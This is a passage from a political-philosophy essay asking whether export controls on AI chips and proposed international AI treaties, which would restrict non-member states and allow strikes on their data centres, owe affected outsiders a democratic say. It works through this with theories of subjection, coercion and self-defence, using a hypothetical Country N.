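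Territory matters at the last step because each state can refuse to give effect to foreign law on its own soil, so no foreign court can make the final decision there. A state may therefore claim jurisdiction (a legal right to act) abroad without having authority there. Whether international law permits the claim is a separate question. Beckman's example is the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London in 1998. Spain claimed universal jurisdiction over crimes against humanity and issued the warrant, but British courts and ministers decided what would happen to him. The British government eventually released him on grounds of ill health.

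The effects doctrine is a harder case, and closer to restrictions on chips. It developed in American courts and allows the United States to regulate conduct abroad that has effects on its territory. The government has used it against bribery, cartels and trade with countries under American sanctions. The French bank BNP Paribas paid penalties of $10 billion, according to Beckman, for violating sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The legal scholar Austen Parrish objects that such laws control the conduct of foreigners who have no voice in making them.

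Beckman replies that the bank's payment doesn't show that it was subject to American law. A bank that defied the United States could have lost its access to American markets or had its assets there frozen, so it had good reason to pay whether or not it had a duty to. He distinguishes conformity, which a government can buy or extort, from compliance with an authority. The European Union has shown that authority lay with it by making it unlawful for European companies to cooperate with some American sanctions. In his view, authority would have lain with the European Union even without this measure, because a foreign rule that a state allows to take effect still depends on that state's permission.

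On this account the reseller in Country N is in the same position as the bank. She applies to Washington for a licence because her suppliers will drop her if she doesn't, and Country N's parliament could forbid her to apply. If Country N's courts chose to enforce the American rule, she would be subject to it through the legal system of a country where she already has a vote.

The claim that only one legal system can have authority over a person is the weak point. The review essay *Subjection and inclusion* (2023) objects that two authorities can bind the same person if they regulate different choices. Your own state doesn't set the terms on which you may enter other countries, so a foreign state's border rules needn't compete with its laws. Country N may well have no law about re-exporting chips, in which case an American rule on the subject wouldn't compete with N's laws either.

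Beckman can answer that the American rule still depends on Country N's toleration. But the International Chess Federation can also operate only where states tolerate it, and he counts it as an authority whose subjects should presumptively have a say in it. If the federation has authority over chess players despite needing that toleration, why wouldn't BIS have authority over chip dealers?

One possible difference is what the subjects believe. As *Subjection and inclusion* explains, an association has authority in Beckman's sense only if it claims to create duties legitimately and enough of its members believe that it does. Chess players mostly accept the federation's right to make the rules of chess, whereas chip dealers abroad may obey BIS out of fear. But if this is the difference, foreigners who came to regard American export rules as legitimate would gain a claim to a say in them, while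 those who thought the rules an outrage would have none, which seems backwards.

### Whom the principle picks out, and whom it misses

Andrić has a different objection to the duty account, based on two imaginary countries. Bureaucracia has elaborate traffic laws. Instead of writing its own, Lazyland passes a single law that gives Bureaucracia's rules legal force in Lazyland. Bureaucracia is about to vote on a speed limit for its highways, and the Lazylanders oppose it. The new limit would bind them, so on the duty account they should have a vote. Andrić thinks it obvious that they shouldn't, because the Bureaucracians are running their own affairs and the Lazylanders chose to copy them.

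Taiwan could end up in a similar position if it declared itself bound by the principles of an AI agreement that it can't formally join. On Andrić's reasoning, this would give the Taiwanese no claim to a say in the agreement's council. But nobody would punish the Lazylanders for writing their own traffic laws, whereas Taiwan might lose access to chips or trade if it didn't follow the agreement. The case supports Andrić only to the extent that the copying is voluntary. Beckman's test avoids the problem, because only Lazyland's institutions determine what the law is in Lazyland. Andrić still defends the all-subjected principle, arguing in Bowman's collection that the concept of democracy is linked to that of self-government.

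The principle can also leave out people who seem to have the strongest claim to a vote. Goodin and Arrhenius ask who should vote on a law against polluting rivers. The law imposes duties on polluters and none on the people who drink the water, so on a narrow reading only the polluters get a vote. On the same reading, a cap on training compute binds only the few companies that could exceed it, and the nurse gets no vote, although the drafters think the cap may save her life. On the wide reading she gets a vote, because she too must not train a model above 10^24 FLOP, but this treats her as a potential builder of superintelligence when her concern is that somebody else might build it.

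Goodin and Arrhenius add that governments do much of what matters most without passing laws, such as going to war, leaving treaties and closing borders. People ought to have democratic control over these decisions for the same reasons as over laws, even though the decisions needn't place anyone under a duty. Refusing a shipment of 650 chips and bombing the data centre that houses them are both decisions of this kind.

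In their later article, *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that the all-subjected principle might best be treated as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it in any case. Being under a legal duty is one way of being affected, and perhaps an especially important one. This view includes the nurse and the water drinkers again, but it also brings back the problem that made subjection attractive, which is explaining why the bakery's failed rival gets no vote. The distinction is still useful, because if two people lose equally from a rule and only one of them also has to obey it, that person has an additional complaint.

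### Three people in Country N

The accounts can be tested on three people who all lose something. The first is the reseller, who wants to sell used AI servers to a Chinese-owned company in a neighbouring country and needs an American licence to do so. The second runs the laboratory that planned the language model for schools and clinics. Under an agreement like MIRI's, no supplier will sell it chips. The third is an official in the ministry that commissioned the model. Because the book draft speaks of non-members violating its articles, it treats her state as having a duty to respect them. (Whether a treaty can create such a duty is a question of treaty law.)

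| Account of subjection | Reseller | Laboratory head | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a claimed legal duty | Yes | No | Yes, through her state |
| Liable to a legal sanction | Yes, under American law | No; the suppliers are | No court could try her, though members could attack the data centre |
| Living permanently under the body of law (López-Guerra) | No | No | No |
| Under an authority that can make its claim good (Beckman) | No, unless Country N's courts apply the American rule | No | No, unless Country N gives the agreement legal force |

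These answers use the narrow reading of each rule. On a wide reading, the laboratory head would be subject to the American re-export rule, but only because she, like anyone else, could smuggle chips, which has nothing to do with her grievance. The official's case is awkward because the duty falls on her state, and it isn't obvious whether the say should go to her government, which speaks for Country N abroad, or to the country's 40 million people.

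A "yes" in the table doesn't guarantee a vote either. For Beckman, subjection is a strong reason for inclusion, but other reasons can defeat it, and it counts only if the body ought to be democratic. Someone who thinks experts should run an emergency council on superintelligence could accept that Country N is subject to the council and still deny the country a say.

The laboratory head gets "no" in every row, although she may lose more than the reseller does. A regime could put the other two in the same position without giving up any of its power over them. The drafters could delete every reference to violation from the protective-action clause, and members could announce that they will destroy any data centre above a certain size, wherever it is. The official's state would no longer have any supposed duty, but its data centre would be in as much danger as before. The American government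 could replace the re-export rule with chips that stop working when they leave an approved location. The reseller would then be free to sell her servers to anyone, but buyers elsewhere would have no use for them.

Both changes would satisfy Andrić's advice to stop making laws for outsiders. Beckman distinguishes authority from naked power, such as a terrorist gang's, and insists that people outside the demos still have interests that decision-makers may not ignore. He could therefore condemn the attack on the data centre as wrong, but not as undemocratic, because on his view democracy is an ideal only for decisions that claim authority over people. On the legal accounts, member states would owe outsiders less of a say if they stopped addressing rules to them but kept using force against them.

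## Whether denying chips is coercion

According to other theories, a state owes people a say when it coerces them, whether or not it places them under a legal duty. On this view, members of an AI agreement who bombed the data centre would still face claims from people in Country N, even if they never called it a violation. The best-known argument of this kind is about immigration. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that a democracy has no right to control its borders unilaterally, because it uses and threatens force there against foreigners as well as citizens.

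### Abizadeh's argument about borders

Abizadeh's argument starts from personal autonomy, which he takes to be the core value of democratic theory. He borrows three conditions for it from Raz. An autonomous person has the mental capacity to form and pursue projects, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence, meaning that nobody subjects her to their will through coercion or manipulation. Coercion always violates her independence, even if it leaves her with plenty of good options. For example, a slave whose master allows her many attractive choices is still subject to his will.

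Abizadeh's next premise is that, because coercion always invades autonomy, states must either give up coercive practices or justify them to the people they coerce. For a liberal, in his sense of the word, good reasons that respect everyone as free and equal can be enough. A democrat also requires that the people coerced have a real chance to take part in the decision. Without that requirement, an enlightened autocrat's decrees would be legitimate as long as they were fair.

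The last premise is that border controls coerce outsiders. It follows that a state owes outsiders a part in deciding its border policy.

Abizadeh distinguishes subjecting someone to coercion from successfully coercing her, so people can be subject to coercion even if no guard has ever touched them. On his account, American border law subjects a Zambian to coercion whether guards turn her back, she stays away for fear of prison, she crosses illegally, or she never wanted to go. The law against murder likewise threatens people who have no wish to kill anyone.

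Defenders of closed borders often argue that a self-governing people must be able to decide who joins it. Abizadeh objects that this assumes we already know which people is entitled to govern itself. He treats the demos as unbounded in principle, so a country may control its border on its own only if institutions open to everyone have delegated that power to it. If the rules on selling American chips coerce outsiders, the same objection applies to the claim that those sales are America's own business.

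He thinks a world referendum is unnecessary, because joint institutions between states could be enough, as could a right for some foreigners to take part in another country's domestic process. He would give a larger say to foreigners who need to enter a country to have adequate options, and perhaps the largest to its citizens. But on his view, how much an option matters to you affects only the size of your say. You have no claim to a say unless the state subjects you to coercion, which distinguishes his view from the all-affected principle.

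### Miller's reply: closing one door

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, accepts that border controls restrict freedom but denies that they give outsiders democratic rights. He distinguishes coercion from prevention. He defines coercion as forcing someone into "some relatively specific course of action" by threatening bad consequences (quoted in Nguyen 2014, *The Debate of Immigration*), as a mugger does when he demands your money. Prevention rules out one course of action and leaves the others open.

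In Miller's example, Peter wants to take Jane to a Thai restaurant, and she says she will come only if he picks another kind. Peter has lost an option, but he can still choose among many restaurants, so it would be odd to say that Jane has taken away his independence. Miller thinks a wall around a country is similar. Putting a migrant in handcuffs and forcing her onto a plane is coercive, but the wall only stops her from entering one place. Prevention still has to be justified, but the migrant doesn't have to be given a say in the decision.

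This reply has limits that matter for chips. Nguyen notes that Miller thinks prevention comes closer to coercion the more alternatives it rules out. According to Abizadeh's *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010), Miller also accepts that prevention requires democratic justification when it leaves people without an adequate range of options.

In that article Abizadeh changes the restaurant case so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter if he eats Thai food. Peter can still eat anywhere else, so on Miller's account this is only prevention, yet she has plainly coerced him. Abizadeh also points out that the law against murder forbids one kind of act and leaves everything else open. If preventive laws need no democratic justification, then neither does much of the criminal law or the law of property, which he thinks a democrat can't accept.

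Miller's other defence is that you can avoid the force by not doing what the law forbids. Abizadeh replies that this confuses threatening force with using it. Someone who keeps quiet because the law threatens prison has avoided prison, but the threat has still silenced her. Miller had made the same criticism of Friedrich Hayek in 1989.

Abizadeh's argument is stronger than Miller's where someone threatens force. But he agrees with Miller that Jane doesn't coerce Peter in the original example, because she only withholds her company. A supplier that withholds chips looks more like that Jane than like the one who threatens to kill.

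### Valentini's wider account

Valentini, in *Coercion and (Global) Justice*, drops the requirement of a threat. On her account, one agent coerces another if it "foreseeably and avoidably places non-trivial constraints" on the other's freedom, compared with what that freedom would be without the intervention. The agent need not issue a command or intend to constrain anyone. A chief executive who dismisses half the workforce coerces the people who lose their jobs, even if the company would otherwise have gone bankrupt. If you lock your front door without knowing that your flatmate has forgotten her keys, you haven't coerced her, because you couldn't have foreseen the result. Eating the last biscuit isn't coercion either, because the constraint it places on others is trivial.

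She calls this interactional coercion. In what she calls systemic coercion, a system of rules constrains people, and everyone who supports the system by complying with it shares responsibility. In a slave society, that includes people who own no slaves.

Valentini's account is deliberately broad. Calling an act coercive means only that it needs a justification, so a court that rightly jails a criminal still coerces him. But she is asking when principles of justice apply, not who should have a vote. Using her account to argue that Country N is owed a say also requires Abizadeh's premise that coercion requires the participation of the people coerced. Her account and his premise together would entitle every dismissed employee to take part in decisions about dismissals. Some people would welcome that, but it is a much larger claim than Abizadeh's. The idea that coercion alone entitles people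 to a say becomes less plausible as a theory counts more acts as coercive.

### Six ways to keep chips from Country N

None of these three theorists writes about chips. The table applies their definitions to measures ranging from a commercial refusal to an attack, and gives the most likely answer to whether each measure coerces anyone.

| Measure | Abizadeh | Miller | Valentini |
|---|---|---|---|
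| A firm declines to sell | No | No | Usually not |
| A state forbids its own firms to sell | Yes, the firms, but not the buyers | No | Yes, the firms and the buyers |
| A state threatens third-country firms that sell | Yes, the firms, but not the buyers | No | Yes, the firms and the buyers |
| All suppliers refuse together | Unclear | Close to it, if few adequate options remain | Yes, as a system |
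| A foreign state monitors or disables a chip after sale | Unclear | Disabling is prevention; "admit inspectors or lose the chip" is coercion | Yes, if it disables the chip |
| A foreign state sabotages a data centre | Yes, if it uses or authorises force against people | Yes, if it uses force against people | Yes |

A chipmaker that prefers richer customers leaves Country N about where it would be if the company didn't exist, which is hardly a constraint by Valentini's baseline. The dismissed employees differ because they already had jobs. Similarly, a firm would come closer to coercing the laboratory if it cancelled a delivery the laboratory had planned around.

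When a government forbids a willing seller to supply chips, it stops a sale that would otherwise go through, so on Valentini's account it restricts the buyer's freedom. The restriction isn't trivial either, since Country N wants its model for schools and clinics, and Valentini gives access to education and health care as examples of what isn't trivial. Abizadeh would look at whom the government threatens, which is the exporter. He denies that a Nigerian law against homosexuality coerces an American who stays at home, because the law applies to what people do in Nigeria. For the same reason, an export ban that applies only to shipments from American ports seems not to coerce the head of Country N's laboratory.

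Some laws do threaten firms in other countries. Abizadeh's example is the Helms-Burton Act of 1996, by which the United States threatens non-American companies that trade with Cuba. He thinks such laws must be justified to outsiders, just as border laws must. On his view, American pressure would give the distributor in Singapore who wants to ship a server to Country N a claim to a say in the American rule. Beckman would deny this, because he thinks a foreign company that gives in to such pressure has not come under American authority.

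But this gives a say only to the distributor, not to Country N, which is in Cuba's position. One way to include a buyer in Country N is to compare her with a traveller. Many states fine airlines that carry passengers without the right papers, so airline staff turn people away at check-in, before they reach a border guard. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* treats these carrier sanctions as hidden coercion and argues that they cannot be justified. If the state coerces the traveller through the airline, perhaps it also coerces the buyer through the distributor. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a traveller who got past the airline would still meet armed officers at the border, while a buyer who got the chips could use them unless members had also authorised force against her.

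If every supplier refuses, whether the refusal is coercive depends on what Country N's people can still do. Raz's condition requires an adequate range of options, not any particular one, and a country without 650 H100s can still train nurses, hire translators and use foreign models. Miller could therefore say that even a complete embargo on AI chips is prevention rather than coercion. That would be harder to say of the MIRI drafts, because their controls extend to ordinary phone and laptop processors. If members withheld those too, the loss to hospitals and schools would be much greater than the loss of one AI project, and Miller's concession about adequate options would apply.

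The loss also affects people within Country N unevenly. Abizadeh holds that a threat can be coercive without physical force if it eliminates an option fundamental to a person's projects. *A Proposed Solution to the Democratic Boundary Problem* (Miglino, 2021) bases its account on a similar idea, that coercion entitles someone to inclusion only if it interferes with their ability to define and pursue a life plan. The laboratory head could meet this test, since she may have spent her career on software for the national language, but the nurse who would have used the software probably couldn't.

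The drafts also use access to chips as an incentive to join, since Country N can have them if it signs. This fits Miller's definition of coercion well, because it closes one option in order to push a government into another, as a mugger does. BIS's warning to governments that tolerate evasion has the same form, since BIS demands particular conduct and names the penalties. So although a flat refusal to sell is prevention, refusing to sell unless a government meets certain terms may be coercion.

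Remote control of chips is harder to classify. Switching off a chip that the laboratory already owns takes away something it had, and Valentini counts secretly depriving someone of valuable resources as coercion. Abizadeh defines physical force as acting on a person's body or restricting the space in which it can move. Disabling a chip does neither, although he allows that other ways of pre-empting people's choices may also be coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, one might also want to count as coercion destructive acts against property that aim to constrain what the owner can do. That would cover disabling a chip, as well as a cyberattack that wrecks a data centre with nobody inside.

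Abizadeh, following the philosopher Philip Pettit, thinks a state already coerces people when its agents watch them and stand ready to use force if they break the law, even though the monitoring itself takes nothing away. The state can do this through a secret directive as much as through a published statute. A chip that reports its location to an agency able to send saboteurs would put its owner in a similar position. The comparison would fail if the agency could only refuse the owner's next order for chips.

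Bombing a staffed data centre is coercion on any of these accounts. For Abizadeh, the coercion begins earlier, when members able to attack authorise their forces to do so. The protective-action clause in the MIRI drafts would therefore subject people in Country N to coercion from the day it took effect, even if nobody there ever ordered a chip. It would apply to nurses as well as laboratory heads, just as murder law applies to people who would never kill, and it would apply to people in member states too. If Abizadeh is right, Country N's best claim to a say comes from this clause rather than from the export rules.

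Some of his critics would still exclude cases he includes. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* argues that coercion requires democratic legitimation only for people involuntarily and indefinitely subject to it. By that test, a standing threat against every large data centre would probably need legitimation, but a single raid on one shipment probably wouldn't. Members might answer that Country N could end the denial of chips by joining, but the nurse can't sign a treaty.

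### Is anyone entitled to buy a chip?

Members could object that nobody else has a right to their chips. If I refuse to lend you my car, I haven't threatened you, and adding "unless you mow my lawn" turns the refusal into an offer. Whether "join or go without" is an offer or a threat seems to depend on whether Country N was entitled to the chips without joining.

Draper makes a similar distinction about deportation. If there is no right to cross international borders, a border wall might not infringe anyone's rights, even presumptively. But a migrant who crosses a border keeps her right not to be seized and forcibly moved by officials. The same reasoning would excuse refusing to sell chips to Country N, but not destroying chips it already owns.

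Valentini does not define coercion in terms of what people are entitled to. If only unjust restrictions counted as coercion, a rightly jailed criminal would not be coerced, and one could no longer ask whether a particular act of coercion was just. On her approach, Country N's lack of a right to chips might help to justify the denial, but the denial could still be coercion and so need justification.

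Even if we start from entitlements, Country N may have a right that other governments not forbid willing companies to sell it chips, although it has no right to buy from any particular company. Similarly, a job applicant has no right to a particular job but can complain if a third party blacklists her. If so, the government ban is worse than a company's refusal to sell, although both leave the laboratory without chips.

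The MIRI drafters can answer the second right by saying that nobody is entitled to buy chips freely if unsupervised chips could help someone build a machine that destroys humanity. That would justify stopping Country N's planned run, since members would forbid their own companies to do the same. It is a weaker justification for withholding chips for the smaller runs that members would allow themselves under inspection. If Country N offered to admit the same inspectors without joining, refusing to sell it chips would protect nobody from an unsupervised model and would look more like pressure to sign.

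### Monopoly and domination

A refusal to supply chips also constrains a state more when it has no other supplier. In the familiar case of the suitors, the woman has the right to decide whom to marry. Carens accepts this in his chapter in *Membership within and beyond Borders* (2024), but adds that her choice was less free than it seems, because marriage law and the penalties of staying single had already shaped it. He warns that asking who has a say in one decision can draw attention away from such background conditions. For Country N, the important condition is that a few firms, and the governments with authority over them, control almost the whole chip supply.

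Republican political theorists such as Pettit call a person dominated, and therefore unfree, if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if that person never uses it. Their standard example is a slave with a kindly master. Abizadeh says that his own condition of independence closely mirrors the republican one. Country N can currently order its chips without an American licence, but BIS could require one next month. On the republican view, N's laboratory already depends on Washington's goodwill.

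Monopoly matters because a second supplier would weaken that dependence. China has its own chip industry, so a country that the United States refused might still find a seller there. Under the report draft, the two governments would have to act together. This might make the controls much harder to evade, as the drafters want, but it would also end the rivalry that now gives Country N some protection.

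Whether this is domination depends partly on how essential the chips are. A monopoly on one model of luxury car gives its maker little power over anyone's life. AI chips are somewhere between luxury cars and medicine, and will become more essential as schools and hospitals come to rely on them. Ordinary processors are already close to essential. Whether this is domination also depends on how arbitrary the power is. A council that could refuse chips only for published reasons, after hearing the buyer and subject to appeal, would have less arbitrary power than one that could refuse at will.

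Monopoly therefore supports a claim to a say more directly than a refusal does. A delivery may be all that a refused buyer wants, but it doesn't resolve a complaint of domination, because the supplier can still stop the next one. The buyer's consent to harsh terms also shows little when there is no other seller. Carens makes the same point about temporary migrant workers who accept few legal rights to enter a country, since desperate people will agree to almost anything.

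### Coerced by the controls, endangered by AI

Defenders of Country N might say that the agreement coerces its people, while AI development abroad only affects them. If coercion entitles people to a say and being affected doesn't, these defenders could demand a say in the controls without conceding that everyone else deserves a say in what N's laboratory builds.

Abizadeh's account supports part of this contrast. A company that trains a dangerous model doesn't threaten people to make them change their conduct or authorise force against them, so on his view it doesn't coerce them, even if their lives are at stake. But on the same account, a state that merely forbids its own firms to sell doesn't coerce the buyer in Country N either. His account therefore supports the contrast for protective actions and for threats against third-country firms, but probably not for an ordinary export ban, which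 is the measure Country N is most likely to face.

Valentini's account treats the export ban as coercive, but it treats AI risk the same way. A person killed by an AI system loses all her options, and if the developers could have foreseen and avoided her death, they coerced her. If governments knowingly allowed such development, their laws would be part of a coercive system too. The chance that a risk never materialises also matters less on this account because, according to *The Third Wave of Theorizing Global Justice* (2013), Valentini thinks one can constrain a person's freedom by making her options less secure as well as by removing them.

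Some developers can still foresee a catastrophe more easily than others. Country N's model would be smaller than many that already exist, so its laboratory can reasonably say that nobody could foresee a catastrophe from it. A company training the most capable system yet built, after warnings from its own researchers, would find that harder to say. By contrast, everyone involved can foresee the effect of refusing to supply chips to Country N, because that effect is the purpose of the refusal.

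So one can't define coercion narrowly for AI risk and broadly for export controls. On the narrow definition, the nurse in Country N has a claim to a say in the clause that authorises attacks on data centres, but not in a foreign company's next training run, even if the training run is more likely to kill her.

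## When outsiders' AI development endangers everyone

The all-affected principle also works against Country N. If its training run could harm everyone, then everyone has a claim to a say in whether it goes ahead, just as the Danes did in the site of a Swedish nuclear plant. Supporters of an AI agreement reason similarly when they propose to restrict states that never joined. Under both MIRI drafts, members would declare that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens all of them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues in a post about non-members that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo the caution of every state inside it. If only the careful states slow down, the reckless ones may take the lead.

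It takes several steps to get from this danger to a right to restrict Country N. MIRI don't set them out formally, but the argument could run like this:

1. Country N's training run could seriously harm people everywhere.
2. If a decision could seriously harm people, they have standing in it, meaning that whoever makes the decision must hear their objections.
3. People everywhere therefore have standing in Country N's decision.
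4. People with standing may constrain a dangerous decision if they can't protect themselves in any other way.
5. People everywhere may therefore constrain Country N's run if nothing less would protect them.
6. The members of the AI agreement may exercise this right on everyone's behalf, by denying chips and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres.
7. The members may therefore do these things to Country N.

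Someone can accept the first three steps and reject the rest. Even the first is less secure than it looks.

### How dangerous is the run?

Expert estimates of the danger from advanced AI vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. They cite Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who in 2023 gave a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction,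 if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, so most respondents put the chance below 10 percent.

Most of these figures date from 2023, so they show the spread of expert opinion better than they show what experts believe now. They also concern different questions, because survey respondents were judging what would happen *if* someone built such an AI, while Bengio and Amodei were judging how things would turn out overall.

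None of the estimates is about a run like Country N's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 x 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B took about as much as Country N's run would. Neither has caused a catastrophe, so another model of the same size and design would probably add very little danger. But Country N's run would be much safer now than in 2031, because better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same compute every year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, then in five years 5 x 10^24 FLOP will be enough to train a model as capable as one that would take about 1.2 x 10^27 FLOP today, which is 120 times the level of training compute that GPT-4 was the first to pass.

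A very small probability may still be enough for standing when the possible harm is this great. If the run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000. At one in a billion it would be eight. Unfortunately, nobody has a method that can distinguish these two probabilities for a model that doesn't exist yet. (How to weigh such a risk against the benefits that Country N would lose is a further question.)

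The drafters set the cap low and apply it to everyone because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, so their case doesn't depend on showing that this run is dangerous. A speed limit likewise binds a careful driver on an empty road. On this argument, the danger comes from letting anyone train a model of any size, and Country N's run matters mainly as an exception that others would follow. This version of the first premise is more plausible, but it supports a general rule much better than it supports an attack on one country.

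### From being heard to taking part

Suppose the training run does endanger people abroad. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, doubts that this would entitle them to take part in the decision. Job candidates may have a great deal at stake, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Miller thinks affected people can usually demand only that the decision-makers give their interests due consideration. Sometimes they should also be able to put their case in a consultation, and in still fewer cases they should belong to the deciding body.

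By this standard, foreigners could insist that Country N's government take the danger to them seriously. Because their lives may depend on the outcome, they could probably also insist that the government hear evidence from foreign scientists before the run begins. These claims are enough for standing as the second premise defines it, but they fall well short of a veto. People in Country N have the same claims against every government whose laboratories endanger them.

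More broadly, Miller argues that theorists have treated the boundary problem as a single question when it has three parts. The *domain* of a decision is where and to whom it applies. The *constituency* is the people entitled to take part in making it. The *scope* is the range of issues the deciding body may take up. Oxford City Council, for example, can decide about rubbish collection within the city but not about health services. Ideally, the three match, so that people decide only for themselves and only on matters that are properly theirs. If they don't match, one can change any of the three.

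The all-affected principle covers only who should get a vote in a decision. Applied to Country N's training run, it would add the rest of humanity to the country's electorate, and the new voters would outnumber the existing ones by about 200 to one. MIRI instead wants to move the decision from Country N's government to a body with power over large training runs everywhere.

The first dispute is therefore about domain. Country N regards a data centre on its own soil as its own business, while the members think no state may decide alone on a risk to everyone. They can't settle who should vote until they agree which body should decide. Miller makes a similar point about fishing quotas. Fishermen have an interest in them, but that interest doesn't determine whether a local, national or regional authority should set them.

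A narrow scope might make a worldwide domain easier to accept. Country N could give up authority over training runs above a certain size and keep it over everything else, much as Oxford runs its own rubbish collection but not its hospitals. The MIRI drafts have a worldwide domain and a wider scope that includes algorithm research and ordinary processors, but they limit the constituency to members or, in the report draft, to a council of two governments.

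One could correct this mismatch by giving Country N a part in the decisions or by limiting the decisions to the members' own territory. Miller generally prefers the second kind of remedy. He thinks states should stop making laws for people abroad and rely on reciprocal arrangements with other governments, unless such laws are essential for self-defence, such as to ward off an imminent terrorist attack.

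### Defence against a threat

The MIRI drafters claim this exception. They cite Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the "inherent" right of states to defend themselves if an armed attack occurs. They argue that self-defence may require members to act before anyone has built superintelligence, because it could arise quickly and threaten everyone.

International lawyers usually distinguish this kind of action from defence against an attack that is about to happen. Rise to Peace's *Prevention or Provocation?* (2025) traces the narrower right to the *Caroline* case of 1837, which allows a state to use force only against an immediate threat that leaves it no choice of means. Preventive war, against a danger that may arise later, remains broadly unlawful. Some commentators think the word "inherent" in Article 51 preserves an older and wider right to strike first, according to *The Legality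 of an Attack against Iranian Nuclear Facilities*, from the Israeli research institute INSS. In 2004 a high-level UN panel saw no need to rewrite or reinterpret the article. It advised states with good arguments and evidence for preventive action to take them to the Security Council, according to *Jus Ad Bellum in the Age of WMD Proliferation* (2008).

Country N's run hardly fits even the wider reading, because its government isn't planning to attack anyone. The drafters avoid this problem in Article XII by requiring only that a state "imminently intends" to begin activities aimed at superintelligence, whereas the *Caroline* test requires an imminent attack. They also presume that any unauthorised run above the cap has that aim, so a health ministry that had just received its servers for such a run would meet the Article XII test.

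Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but not that the law allows them. The Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* concludes that the air strikes did not qualify as self-defence, because there was no open sign that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack and negotiations were still going on. The Security Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Weise (2010) accepts that lawyers' current interpretation of self-defence doesn't permit a state to destroy another's nuclear facilities, but argues that they should change it because nuclear weapons pose a unique threat to humanity. The MIRI drafters need a similar change in the law.

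There is a good moral argument for letting states use force against dangerous AI development before an armed attack. A nuclear weapon normally kills nobody until someone decides to use it, so other states can try to deter its owner. If MIRI are right, a superintelligence could kill everyone without any government wanting it to, and the last safe moment to stop it might come before training ends. If a state had strong evidence that a particular training run would end this way, it would be hard to insist that the state wait for an armed attack. But the argument depends on that evidence, and a legal presumption cannot replace it. The argument is weak for a model in the same class as one that anybody could download in 2025.

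Self-defence also doesn't justify everything in the drafts. The justification ends when the threat does, so even a justified strike on one training run wouldn't entitle the members to decide which chips Country N may own for the next thirty years. The MIRI Technical Governance Team wants to make staying outside economically costly, for example by banning imports of AI services from non-members. It is concerned, among other things, that even harmless non-members are expensive to monitor. Avoiding that expense may be a sensible reason to want them to join, but it doesn't count as self-defence.

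Self-defence does not give anybody a say either, because each threatened state may act without consulting the others it claims to protect. Country N would have the same right against an American or Chinese laboratory that endangered its people, but it lacks the means to exercise it.

### Harm and imposed risk

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people against their will only to prevent harm to others. He didn't require an attack, and he counted a definite risk of damage as a reason to consider restrictions. If the run endangers foreigners, Country N can't defend it as a purely private matter, however good its intentions.

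But almost every activity imposes some risk on someone. A driver endangers pedestrians on every trip, and nobody thinks this entitles them to forbid her to drive. Within a country, traffic law sets the acceptable level of risk. It fixes speed limits and requires insurance, and it also protects the driver when she is the one walking. Country N and the members have no such common law for AI.

Mill added that a risk of harm doesn't always justify interference, even though nothing else can. His principle concerns a society's power over its own members, so it doesn't settle the dispute about domain, which was whether the states in the agreement may exercise that kind of power over Country N.

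In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a version of the harm principle already familiar in his time was empty. If freedom is the right to do whatever doesn't injure others, and injuring people means doing something to them that you have no right to do, then the definition is circular. Applied to AI, "do no harm" can't settle which risks Country N may impose, because we need to know which risks it may impose before we can say whether the run would wrong anyone.

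### A common law or a safe distance

Kant's own argument starts from insecurity. He accepts the ordinary assumption that you may not treat someone as an enemy until he has actively injured you, but only if you both live under the same law, which gives each of you security against the other. If you don't, he argues, your neighbour threatens you merely by living nearby in a lawless condition. You may therefore compel him either to enter a common legal order with you or to leave your neighbourhood. Kant bases this on the principle that all people who can influence one another must live under some civil constitution.

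This argument fits AI better than self-defence does. The members wouldn't have to prove that Country N's run will hurt anyone. It would be enough that no shared law gives either side security against the other's laboratories. But the argument applies equally to both sides, because a powerful state with its own AI laboratories is at least as lawless a neighbour to Country N as Country N is to it.

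On this argument, you may demand that your neighbour enter a legal order *with* you, so you must enter it too. Kant defines legal equality as a relationship in which nobody can bind another by law without also being subject to a law that could bind him in the same way. He defines freedom as obeying only laws you could have consented to. An order in which one side makes the rules and the other obeys them would satisfy neither definition.

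The book draft comes closer to such an order. If Country N joined, it would get a vote in the conference and, like any other member, could block an amendment to the main text. Under the report draft, an amendment would take effect as soon as the council agreed on it. Other members could recommend changes, but the council would have no duty to adopt them. The United States and China would accept the same training cap as everyone else, which counts in their favour, but they alone could change it. Even on Kant's test, which asks whether people *could* have consented rather than whether they voted, it is hard to see why Country N would consent to a law that two other governments could rewrite without it.

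Kant also allows the neighbour to move away. No country can move out of range of a superintelligence, but staying below the cap and admitting inspectors would have much the same effect. Kant's argument seems to leave Country N this option, while the MIRI drafts would keep a presumption against selling it chips even if it did both.

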